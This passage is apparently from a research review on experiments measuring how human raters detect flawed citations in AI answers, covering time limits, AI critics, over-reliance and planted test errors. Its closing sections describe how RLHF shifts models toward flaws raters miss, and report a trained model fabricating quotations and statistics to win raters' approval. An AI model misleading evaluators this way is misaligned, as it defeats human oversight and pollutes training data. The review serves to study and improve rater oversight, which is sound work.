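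The share of links raters open also limits how many swapped sources they can catch. If they opened only 26% of links, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, they could catch at most 26% of the swapped sources, plus any they recognized by a suspicious title or address. More time to read wouldn't help with the unopened 74%. This is another reason to record clicks and, if possible, how far raters scroll.

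The "find" step usually takes longer for a bad citation than for a good one. A rater whose link leads to Okafor's paper can stop searching on reaching the 25-minute result, but one sent to Brandt's paper on naps has to keep looking until it seems clear that the result isn't there. Short time limits may therefore leave raters unsure about many bad citations. If they approve the answer when unsure, they will miss flaws, while if they flag everything they haven't confirmed, they may catch more flaws but will also reject sound citations whose supporting passage is hard to find. This is another reason to include clean controls in any experiment on time.

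### Short time limits

The clearest contrast between short and long reading times comes from a test of reading comprehension, not of citations. For *QuALITY* (2021), Pang, Parrish and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions about articles of up to 6,000 words. In one condition, people read the question first, then had 40 seconds with the article and five more seconds to choose among four answers. They got 48.2% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. People with no time limit agreed with the final answer key 91.2% of the time.

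This gap exaggerates the effect of time. The question writers earned bonuses for questions that most timed readers got wrong and most untimed readers got right. The untimed readers' votes also helped determine the answer key. Untimed readers could also build an understanding of the whole text, because they read each article once and then answered 20 questions about it. That took them about 50 to 60 minutes, or roughly three minutes per question.

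The study also included easy questions to check that timed readers were paying attention. One kind asked who had said a certain line, which a reader could find with a single text search. People answered the easy questions correctly 83.8% of the time under the same 45-second limit. Checking for a fabricated quotation is similar, because the rater only has to search the paper for its words. An overstated finding is more like the harder questions, because the limitation that makes it wrong may be in a different part of the paper. A tight time limit would probably reduce detection of overstatements much more than detection of fabricated quotations or dead links.

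The timed readers also improved with practice, from 39.5% accuracy in the first round to 58.4% in the last, under the same time limit. Pang, Parrish and colleagues think the readers found better ways to search. A rating team that gives new raters short time limits and later extends them could mistake this learning for an effect of the extra time.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) varied the time limit more directly. Participants chose between two answers to questions about the same kind of long text, with people arguing for each answer. In a pilot, they had 60, 90 or 120 seconds, depending on the round. Accuracy was almost the same at all three limits, and slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90.

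One explanation is that two minutes is still far too short for a text of about 5,000 words. Another is that people didn't use the time they had. In the main experiment, with a 90-second limit, the median participant finished in 54 to 69 seconds, depending on what help was available. Most stopped early even though they earned a small fixed fee and a larger bonus for each correct answer. Raters who are paid by the answer, with no bonus for accuracy, would have even less reason to use extra time.

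Excerpts helped people more than extra time did. When people saw short passages that the writers had picked out to support each answer, they were more accurate than with the full text alone, and their median time fell from 69 to 54 seconds, because they could skip most of the "find" step. A rating interface that takes raters straight to the cited passage might likewise improve detection without adding time, but only if the passage is the right one. A rater who sees only a supportive sentence from Okafor's paper may miss the paragraph saying that the trial excluded regular coffee drinkers.

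A time limit can also be irrelevant because people decide long before it ends. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, gave 40 volunteers 15 seconds to find the wrong word, if there was one, in a short AI-written description of a picture. The researchers produced the errors by telling an AI model to guess at unclear details, rather than planting them by hand. When one description wrongly said that a boat was made of wood, only 20% of participants caught the mistake, and the median response took 2.3 of the 15 seconds.

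Everyone in that study had the same time limit, so it can't show how accuracy changes with time. The researchers also sorted the errors into "obvious" and "elusive" partly by how long people took to find them, so citing the sorted data as evidence that subtle errors take longer to find would be circular. The boat example does suggest that a subtle error often gives people no hint that they need to look closer. An overstated finding may also give no hint, since its source is real and the sentence is plausible.

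### Quotation, paraphrase and checking time

How long a check takes depends on how closely the answer follows its source. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had 31 crowdworkers decide whether cited sources supported each sentence of an AI answer. They compared several ways of using the same sources, from quoting them word for word to rewriting them freely. To adjust for different reading speeds, they divided each worker's times by that worker's average for sentences in the quoted answers.

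Workers took more than 40% longer to check sentences when the quotations were paraphrased. The slowest answers to check were those an AI model wrote before another system found citations for them, which took about three times as long as the quoted answers. Their sentences averaged 3.1 citations each, compared with 1.2 for the quoted answers, so workers often had more to read. But the number of citations doesn't explain all of the difference in checking time, because Google's Gemini gave only one citation per cited sentence, and its sentences still took longer than the quoted or paraphrased ones.

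Suppose a rater takes 20 seconds to check a quoted sentence. In four minutes, the rater could check 12 quoted sentences, eight paraphrased ones, or four of the slowest kind. If an answer has 12 cited sentences, that is all of them, two-thirds, or one-third. A flaw planted in a random sentence would then be much more likely to be missed in the slowest kind of answer, even if the rater never made a mistake while checking. If the policy starts to paraphrase more, four minutes may no longer be enough.

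These measurements show how long the workers took, not how accurate they were. The study treated the workers' own judgments as correct, so nobody knows how many bad citations they missed or whether they missed more in the answers that took longer to check. The workers also had an easier job than many raters, because the systems that Worledge and colleagues built cited short passages instead of whole web pages.

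Workers took longer to check the freer answers but found them more useful, because these answers left out irrelevant details and combined information from different sources. A team that required the policy to quote everything would make checking faster but might get worse answers. It could instead require quotations only for the most important claims, as Worledge and colleagues also suggest.

### Why slow raters are not simply better

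Comparing the detection rates of fast and slow raters in ordinary rating data does not establish the effect of time. Parrish and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no correlation between a worker's average time and average accuracy. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who clicked on sources took about twice as long (2.1 minutes rather than 1.1) and were more accurate. Neither result shows what would happen if the same people had more time.

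One reason slower judgments can have a lower detection rate is that harder errors take longer to check. In the invented example from earlier, raters caught 96% of dead links and 28% of overstated findings. Suppose they spend half a minute on each dead link and four minutes on each overstated finding. In the combined data, the slow judgments would have a far lower detection rate than the fast ones. But if the team responded by limiting every check to one minute, raters would miss many of the overstatements they now catch and would catch no more dead links.

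Some slow raters are reading carefully, while others are new, tired or distracted. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people checked sources faster as they gained experience. In data from such a study, the slowest judgments would come disproportionately from beginners. An analyst could therefore find that slow judgments are worse even if every rater would benefit from extra time.

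Finally, catching a flaw can itself change how long a judgment takes. A rater who notices that Brandt's paper is about naps may flag it immediately and move on, or may take longer to go back to the answer, reread the claim and write a comment. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when Theta gave no explanation, adding sources lengthened the average task by about 11 seconds if the answer was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people spent the extra time resolving conflicts between the answer and the sources. If so, some of these people were slower because they had noticed a problem.

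An analyst can adjust for some of this statistically by comparing judgments of the same planted item, or by comparing a rater's quick judgments with their slow ones. But a rater may still spend longer on an item because something about it seemed odd, and the analyst can't see that in a record of minutes and clicks. To make sure that suspicion, skill and difficulty are the same on average in the fast and slow groups, a team has to assign the time at random.

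### Assigning time at random

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned different amounts of time to people checking AI citations. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) examines a related question, how critical thinking changes with the time people have and when they get access to an AI model. A rating team could run the citation experiment in its own queue by randomly assigning raters different amounts of time.

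An experiment could, for example, randomly assign each rater a limit of two or eight minutes per answer, with the same mix of planted items and clean controls in both groups. As before, distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 50% rate would take at least 390 planted judgments per group. Two widely separated limits are better than four closely spaced ones because they should produce a larger difference for the same number of judgments.

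Raters also need a reason to use the longer limit. If they earn a fixed amount per answer, those with eight minutes may leave after two, as most of Parrish and colleagues' participants left early. Paying by the hour, or paying for the full eight minutes even if they finish sooner, would remove that pressure. But the two groups should earn the same per hour, or the team won't know whether their results differed because of the time or the pay.

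The main comparison should be between the groups as assigned, including raters in the eight-minute group who finished in one. Dropping them would leave only those who chose to work slowly, and the benefit of randomization would be lost. The team can still estimate the value of a minute. If *d* is a group's detection rate and *t* is the average time its raters actually spent, the estimate is

$$\frac{d_{\text{long}}-d_{\text{short}}}{t_{\text{long}}-t_{\text{short}}}$$

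Suppose the two-minute group spends an average of 1.5 minutes and catches 45% of planted flaws, while the eight-minute group spends 3 minutes and catches 57%. Each extra minute then adds about 8 percentage points. This estimate applies only to raters who spend longer because of the higher limit, not to those who would spend one minute under either limit. It is also valid only if the limit affects detection solely through the time spent. A countdown clock might make people anxious or discourage them from opening a long paper, so both groups should see the same kind of clock.

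False alarms should be compared in the same way, because if they rise from 5% to 9% while detection rises from 45% to 57%, d′ stays at about 1.5. Results should also be reported separately for each type of flaw, because more time could help raters greatly with overstated findings and not at all with dead links.

Even if extra time helps raters tell flawed answers from sound ones, it reduces how many they can judge in an hour. Suppose that 20% of natural answers are flawed, false alarms stay at 5%, and raters catch 45% of flaws in two minutes or 60% in four. At two minutes per answer, a rater judges 30 answers an hour and approves about 26, of which 12.6% contain a flaw. At four minutes, the rater judges 15 and approves about 13, of which 9.5% contain a flaw. The team gets cleaner training data but only half as much. If raters miss flaws mainly because they don't open links, it may be cheaper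 to try showing the cited passage on the screen before paying for more time.

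## Experiments on raters who have AI assistance

An AI assistant can show raters the cited passage, list suspected flaws, explain why a claim seems right, or recommend a verdict. The main experiments used summaries, code, extracted facts, single sentences and translations rather than citations, but in each one people checked a text for flaws the researchers knew about. The results suggest that people find more flaws when an assistant points them out, and miss more when an assistant argues that a flawed answer is right.

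### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People hired by OpenAI wrote an honest summary and a misleading summary of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They made the flaw in the misleading summary subtle on purpose and recorded what it was. Raters then listed every problem they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques by an AI model and could adopt any of them with a click.

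Assisted raters named the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided raters. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Raters had no time limit, and assisted raters took only slightly longer, mostly because they wrote more critiques.

Assisted raters also made more unjustified complaints. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided raters' critiques valid, and 71% of the assisted raters'. Because valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary while the valid share barely changed, invalid ones must have risen too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Some of the improvement in detection may therefore come from a lower threshold for flagging problems. The study had no clean controls, so it can't show how often assisted raters would have criticized a flawless summary.

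The same problem affects the results on natural flaws. Raters criticized 54% of the AI model's own summaries without assistance and 78% with it, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Those summaries have no answer key, so nobody can say how much of the extra criticism was fair.

### Critiques of code

OpenAI's next version of this idea was CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to criticize code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had found it during a review. They also ran an AI critic on the code, and if it caught the bug in all three attempts, they were supposed to make the bug harder to find.

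The unaided reviewers were contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates in a bar chart without printing the numbers. They think the unaided reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some reviewers also didn't know the programming libraries involved.

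Both AI critics reported imaginary bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the planted bug. A critic can therefore raise its detection rate just by listing more problems, as a rater can by lowering their threshold for flagging.

To test people and CriticGPT together, the researchers pre-filled each reviewer's form with CriticGPT's comments, which the reviewer could delete, edit or add to. Reviewers often deleted comments but seldom added any. Their reviews were much more likely to cover all the serious problems than reviews by people working alone, and about as likely as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's reviews but more than those of people working alone. So people seem to have helped mainly by removing some of CriticGPT's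 imaginary bugs.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT outperformed unaided people 60% of the time. This figure is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the assisted review, not a detection rate. The article also reports that raters sometimes made labeling mistakes after CriticGPT reported imaginary problems. This is an example of *over-reliance*, in which a rater accepts an assistant's wrong judgment and does worse than they would have unaided.

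The 60% figure comes from natural bugs, but only ones that an earlier rater had caught. McAleese and colleagues found these easier for people to spot than the planted bugs, as one would expect. To look for flaws that raters had missed, they ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another rater looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This suggests that raters had missed many natural flaws. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and raters may have accepted some of its mistaken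 critiques.

A smaller experiment on difficult programming problems was better designed to measure how well people tell correct work from flawed work. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Being more suspicious of both solutions wouldn't help them choose. The critiques didn't help significantly either, because the AI critic couldn't find these bugs. A rating team could use the same design by showing raters answers to two different questions, one with a bad citation, along with an AI assistant's comments on both, and asking which answer has the bad citation.

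These critics are old, and OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for deployment. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can examine a whole codebase, and developers can instruct it to report only critical problems or as many problems as possible. There is still a trade-off between catching bugs and raising false alarms, although newer models do better on both.

### Documents, passages and explanations

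In both of these projects, the assistant looked for flaws, but Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested one that usually defended the answer. They had 162 people check facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI model had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. Each person judged 15 answers and, on average, 30% were wrong. The researchers made the wrong answers by telling the model to write plausible but incorrect ones, then editing them to match the correct answers in format and detail.

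One group could search the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the third saw only an AI-written explanation. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check the answer, but they had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model still sometimes explained why an answer was wrong, and the researchers left those explanations in.

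Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), but the share of answers they accepted did. These two averages are enough to estimate each group's detection and false-alarm rates. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, *d* is the detection rate and *a* is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{accuracy}=0.3d+0.7(1-a)$$

$$\text{acceptance}=0.3(1-d)+0.7(1-a)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *a* and gives

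$$d=\frac12+\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{acceptance}}{0.6}$$

Putting *d* back into either equation then gives *a*. The last three columns of the table were calculated this way from the published averages, and Irons and colleagues do not report them.

| What people saw | Average time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 2.0 |
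| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 1.9 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% | 1.8 |

People who saw the explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers, yet d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was almost the same in all three groups. The explanation seems mainly to have made people more willing to accept answers. Average accuracy reflected little of this harm because 70% of the answers were correct, and people who accept more answers get more of those right.

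The derived detection rates are consistent with the tests that Irons and colleagues ran on the wrong answers alone. In those tests, the explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.78 below the passage group. The derived gaps are 33 and 40 percentage points, which implies standard deviations of about 28 and 23 points. Those values are reasonable when each person's score depends on only four or five wrong answers.

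The d′ values are less certain, especially for the explanation group, which rejected very few correct answers. If 28% or 32% of that group's answers were wrong instead of 30%, the detection rate would still be about 40%, but d′ would be about 1.6 or 2.3. So the explanation may have raised or lowered discrimination somewhat, but detection fell by a large amount either way.

If these rates held in training and 20% of the answers in a queue were flawed, about 7% of approved answers would contain a flaw when raters had the full article, 5% when they had the passages and 13% when they had the explanation. The explanation would save about eight seconds per answer compared with the passages, but would more than double the share of approved answers that contain a flaw.

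Participants gave little sign that anything was wrong, and their average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. The explanation group trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other two groups did, although all three trusted their supporting information about equally. Asking raters how confident they are, or whether an assistant is reliable, is therefore a poor substitute for planting errors.

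The explanation had the greatest effect on answers that were lists or summaries, such as the main finding. On short answers, such as the location of a study, the three groups were about equally accurate. An overstated finding is more like a summary than a short answer, so a persuasive explanation could be especially harmful when raters check for overstatement.

People who saw passages also wrongly rejected about 16% of the correct answers, though. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers that the three passages didn't fully cover. The software also chose passages by comparing their words with the answer's, so it could miss an important qualification that was worded differently.

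The researchers excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened enough of the material, so most of these results come from people who looked at it. Ordinary raters often leave sources unopened, so they might benefit less than these participants did from a full document, and more from passages that appear automatically.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied naturally occurring errors in sentences from Google's Gemini. Three trained fact-checkers judged each of 1,918 sentences, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. The researchers' AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

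This AI was more accurate overall than the crowdworkers it assisted, so the researchers focused on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. They measured confidence by running the AI 50 times per sentence and checking how often the usable runs agreed. These sentences were suitable for testing over-reliance because the AI's verdicts on them were right only 60.5% of the time.

Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth worked without it. The table compares three of the groups and splits the results by whether the AI's verdict was right. Raters who saw only evidence didn't see that verdict.

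| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. The AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. Evidence alone helped less when the AI was right but didn't lower accuracy when it was wrong.

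The harm from wrong verdicts is a more secure finding (p < 0.001) than the overall benefit of evidence (p = 0.023). With nine kinds of assistance to compare against the unaided group, one p-value as low as 0.023 could easily occur by chance. In a later batch, raters with the same kind of evidence averaged 75.1% on these sentences, which is encouraging, but that batch had no unaided group.

Which kind of assistance is better depends on how often the AI is right. If raters always responded as they did in the table, full assistance would beat evidence alone once the AI was right about three-quarters of the time. This threshold is rough, because raters may respond differently to easier sentences. A team could reasonably show raters verdicts for dead links, which software can check reliably, but only quotations for overstated findings.

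Irons and colleagues give an explanation that fits both studies. Research on automation has found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information for them, but when it also recommends a decision, they pay less attention and become worse at noticing its mistakes.

Jain and colleagues showed raters two AI arguments, one that a sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. Raters showed no sign of over-relying on the AI, but their accuracy didn't improve. They may have ignored the arguments because the two together were about twice as long as any other form of assistance.

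### Practice and pay

The benefit of evidence disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided raters were 82.7% accurate on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, raters with evidence no longer did significantly better than unaided raters (p = 0.647), and raters who saw the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, did significantly worse (p = 0.004).

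Practice is a plausible explanation, although some of the weaker raters may have left the pool between rounds. The comparison between assisted and unaided raters in the last round is still informative, because it doesn't depend on why the pool improved. A team that tests an assistant on new raters should test it again a few months later.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance on the AI. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI got wrong. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on the same sentences, even with the bonus, and there is no sign that the money made them resist the AI's mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran the assisted groups a week after the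 unaided one.

All these figures combine two kinds of error. Raters who follow the AI miss a flaw when it labels a false sentence accurate, and raise a false alarm when it labels an accurate sentence false. An accuracy score counts both errors the same way, but the difference matters a lot to a team interested in bad citations.

### False error marks in translations

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, measured one of these errors separately by planting mistakes in the material they gave raters as a starting point. The raters were professional translators, who reviewed machine translations in which a person or an AI system had already marked errors. The translators could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones, but they didn't know who or what had made the marks.

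For one document in each of two language pairs, the researchers mixed false error marks in with real ones. They chose one or two words at random that none of three earlier reviewers had marked, and labeled them as major errors. The translators kept an average of 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-English and 24.8% in English-German, although the researchers had expected them to keep almost none.

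Individual translators varied widely around the averages. The median translator kept 8.8% in one language pair and 13.5% in the other, while one English-German translator kept 78.8%. With only eight translators in one group and ten in the other, a single person can change the average considerably. Finding such a person may be more useful to a rating team than knowing the average.

The false marks were random words, so they were probably easier to reject than an AI assistant's own mistakes, which usually come with a plausible reason. If experienced professionals still accepted some of them, raters are likely to also accept false marks that are more convincing.

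The study has less direct evidence about errors that an assistant misses. Translators initially marked about 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems did. When they started from the AI's marks instead, they added enough new ones to bring the total to roughly what they would have found from scratch. So a short list of errors doesn't seem to have made them stop looking. But these were professionals whose job was to mark every error, and an assistant that labels a citation as fine may discourage checking more than an assistant that leaves a sentence unmarked.

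When the translators reviewed their own earlier work, they also added 30% to 41% to the number of errors they had first marked. Some of the benefit of assistance may therefore come from looking at the answer twice. If raters first judge an answer alone and then revise their judgment after seeing an assistant's comments, the team also needs a group that revises without comments.

### Planting errors in the assistant's output

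Over-reliance on an AI assistant is hard to measure if flaws are planted only in the answers. Suppose the assistant catches 95 of 100 planted flaws. Raters who repeat its verdicts without checking will appear excellent, and only the other five items test what they do when it misses a flaw. Those five flaws may also be unusually difficult, so a low detection rate on them wouldn't necessarily be caused by relying on the assistant.

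In Jain and colleagues' study of natural errors, raters with evidence alone were 15 points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. This gap is a misleading sign of over-reliance, because unaided raters were already about 10 points less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, and evidence raised accuracy slightly even on those.

To avoid this problem, a team can show the same answer with a correct comment to some raters and an incorrect comment to others, chosen at random. A third group sees the answer with no comment. The caffeine answer, with either its original link or the swapped link to Brandt's paper, could have these comments:

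| Version of the answer | Correct comment | Incorrect comment |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped source | The linked paper is about naps and doesn't report this result. | The linked paper reports the 25-minute delay. |
| Original source | The linked paper reports the 25-minute delay. | The linked paper didn't measure how long people took to fall asleep. |

The incorrect comments should resemble the assistant's real mistakes in length, tone and level of detail. The easiest way to get them is to run the assistant many times on the same answer and keep one output with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues did something similar for their contrasting arguments, choosing the best-scoring output on each side from 50 runs. This method works only when the assistant's verdict varies between runs, so a team will need to write or prompt for some errors on the other items.

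Irons and colleagues instructed a model to defend wrong answers. This method gives a team more control but may produce unusually persuasive comments. Their model also occasionally explained why an answer was wrong instead of defending it, and those cases may account for some of their participants' 41% detection rate. A team should therefore check what every planted comment recommends and record it in the answer key.

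Incorrect comments should also be rare in a live queue, because raters who often see them may learn to ignore the assistant. If planted items make up 2% of the queue and half of them have incorrect comments, the test adds incorrect comments to only 1% of answers. That shouldn't noticeably change how much raters trust the assistant unless it otherwise makes almost no errors.

### Scoring the four combinations

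An answer can be flawed or sound, and the assistant can be right or wrong about it. For each of the four combinations, the team compares how often raters flag the answer with and without the assistant's comment. The figures for unaided raters come from the earlier example, in which they catch 60% of flaws and have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The other figures here are invented.

| Answer | Assistant's comment | Flagged by unaided raters | Flagged by assisted raters | What the difference measures |
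|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Correctly reports the flaw | 60% | 90% | Benefit of a correct warning |
| Flawed | Wrongly says it is sound | 60% | 35% | Flaws missed through over-reliance |
| Sound | Correctly says it is sound | 5% | 3% | False alarms avoided |
| Sound | Wrongly reports a flaw | 5% | 30% | False alarms caused by over-reliance |

Raters can also rely on the assistant too little. Assisted raters still miss 10% of the flaws that the assistant correctly warned them about, and they flag 3% of the sound answers that it correctly approved.

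The test gives correct and incorrect comments equally often, so the team has to weight the rows by how often the assistant makes each kind of error in ordinary use. Suppose it catches 80% of natural flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers. The overall detection rate for assisted raters is then

$$0.8\times90\%+0.2\times35\%=79\%$$

and their false-alarm rate is

$$0.9\times3\%+0.1\times30\%=5.7\%$$

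This is a large improvement on 60% and 5%, with d′ rising from about 1.9 to 2.4. A team that looked only at the totals would conclude that the assistant was safe to use. But suppose the assistant catches only 30% of overstated findings, and that the rates in the table apply to them too. Assisted raters would catch

$$0.3\times90\%+0.7\times35\%=51.5\%$$

of overstatements, which is less than the 60% they would catch unaided. With these numbers, assistance becomes harmful when the assistant's own catch rate falls below about 45%. The team should therefore measure the assistant's catch rate separately for each kind of flaw and update it whenever the policy or the assistant changes.

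Large effects don't require many test items. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the 60% and 35% detection rates, a team needs about 60 judgments per group, before allowing for repeated judgments by the same raters. Smaller effects require many more. If the budget is limited, it makes sense to start with flawed answers that the assistant wrongly approves, because those mistakes put bad citations into the training data as good examples.

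As with planted answers, judgments of planted comments should stay out of training, and raters should know that some comments are tests. Warning them that the assistant makes mistakes probably won't spoil the measurement. Jain and colleagues repeatedly warned their raters that the AI's output could be misleading, and many of the raters still followed its wrong verdicts.

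## How training against raters changes what they catch

RLHF makes the policy write more of whatever raters approve, including answers whose flaws they miss. Training can therefore lower the detection rate even if every rater checks exactly as before.

### Selection for flaws that raters miss

Suppose the policy's wrong answers come in two styles. Plain answers make a claim in one sentence with one link, while dense answers surround the claim with figures, quotations and several links. Raters catch 60% of the plain answers and 35% of the dense ones, so they approve 40% and 65%. The two styles are equally common at first, so raters catch 47.5% on average.

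RLHF usually rewards the policy for high scores and penalizes it for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known ideal solution to this problem, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer *y* by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

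Here *r* is the reward, and a smaller τ means stronger training. If the reward is the approval rate and τ is 0.1, training multiplies the share of plain wrong answers by e⁴, or about 55, and the share of dense ones by e⁶·⁵, or about 665. Dense answers then make up 665/(665 + 55), or about 92%, of the wrong answers. Raters still catch 35% of dense wrong answers and 60% of plain ones, but average detection falls to 0.92 × 35% + 0.08 × 60%, or about 37%.

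The size of the shift depends on how common dense answers were at the start. If they were 1% of wrong answers, the same training would raise them to 11%, and training twice as strong (τ = 0.05) would raise them to 60%. Picking the best of several drafts has a similar effect. Suppose a reward model always scores dense wrong answers above plain ones. If 1% of drafts are dense, a set of 64 drafts, the most WebGPT used, contains at least one dense draft 47% of the time.

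The policy also writes sound answers, and raters approve those most often. Suppose that 80% of the drafts for a question are sound, 10% are wrong and plain, and 10% are wrong and dense, and that raters approve 95% of the sound ones. By the same formula, training cuts the share of wrong answers from 20% to about 0.7%, but 92% of those that remain are dense. So the policy's citations can improve greatly while raters catch a smaller share of the bad ones. This improvement happens only on questions where the policy already writes some sound answers. Where it has no good source, all its drafts are bad, and training mostly selects the ones that raters miss.

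Real training only approximates this formula, and its reward model can add errors. Shapira and colleagues developed their analysis for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, rather than for citations. In their experiments, rewards favored agreement over correction for a sizable minority of prompts, and behavior drifted in the direction the theory predicts. Whether the same happens with evidence depends on whether raters miss more flaws in some styles than in others.

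### Detection before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approved a model's wrong answers before and after training. The researchers did not plant the errors, but they knew the right answers.

In one task, a model answered questions about the long texts in QuALITY by choosing between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could see the text. In the other task, a model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers dropped applicants who did badly in a practice phase and paid more for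 correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was trained on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question and the arguments for them. The other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programs, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple.

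The table shows the share of wrong answers that raters approved, which Wen and colleagues call the false-positive rate. Subtracting it from 100% gives the detection rate, which counts wrong answers that raters were unsure about as caught.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Detection rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
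| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% to 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53.3% to 29.8% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70.4% to 52.1% |

These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the difference. Raters didn't know which version of the model wrote an answer, and no rater saw the same question twice.

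Raters also put at least as much effort into checking the model's work after it was trained. They used the full three minutes per question for both versions of the model. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds rather than 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

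Greater leniency doesn't explain it either. Let *A* be the share of all answers that raters approved, *E* the share they judged wrongly, and *C* the share that were correct. Approved answers are either missed errors or correct answers that raters accepted. Wrong judgments are either missed errors or correct answers that raters rejected. Adding the two counts the missed errors twice and every correct answer once, so

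$$\text{missed errors}=\frac{A+E-C}{2}$$

Training barely changed *C*. With the task-specific reward model, *A* rose by 6.0 percentage points and *E* by 15.6, so missed errors rose by about 10.8 points and wrong rejections of correct answers by about 4.8. With the general reward model, missed errors rose by about 8.4 points and wrong rejections fell by about 1. For programs, missed errors rose by about 14 points and wrong rejections hardly changed. Raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because greater willingness to approve answers would not by itself explain these results: it should have clearly reduced wrong rejections in all three cases. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of answers, which is worse than chance.

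For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. The models became more accurate, and raters' misses rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in those rewards caused most of the increase in misses, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Fabricated and cherry-picked evidence

The question-answering models had to argue for their choices, and some of their arguments contained bad evidence much like the citation flaws in this field. One question was about redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations containing precise economic figures. A rater agreed because of the "statement and statistics". The untrained model also chose the wrong answer but gave only a loose general argument.

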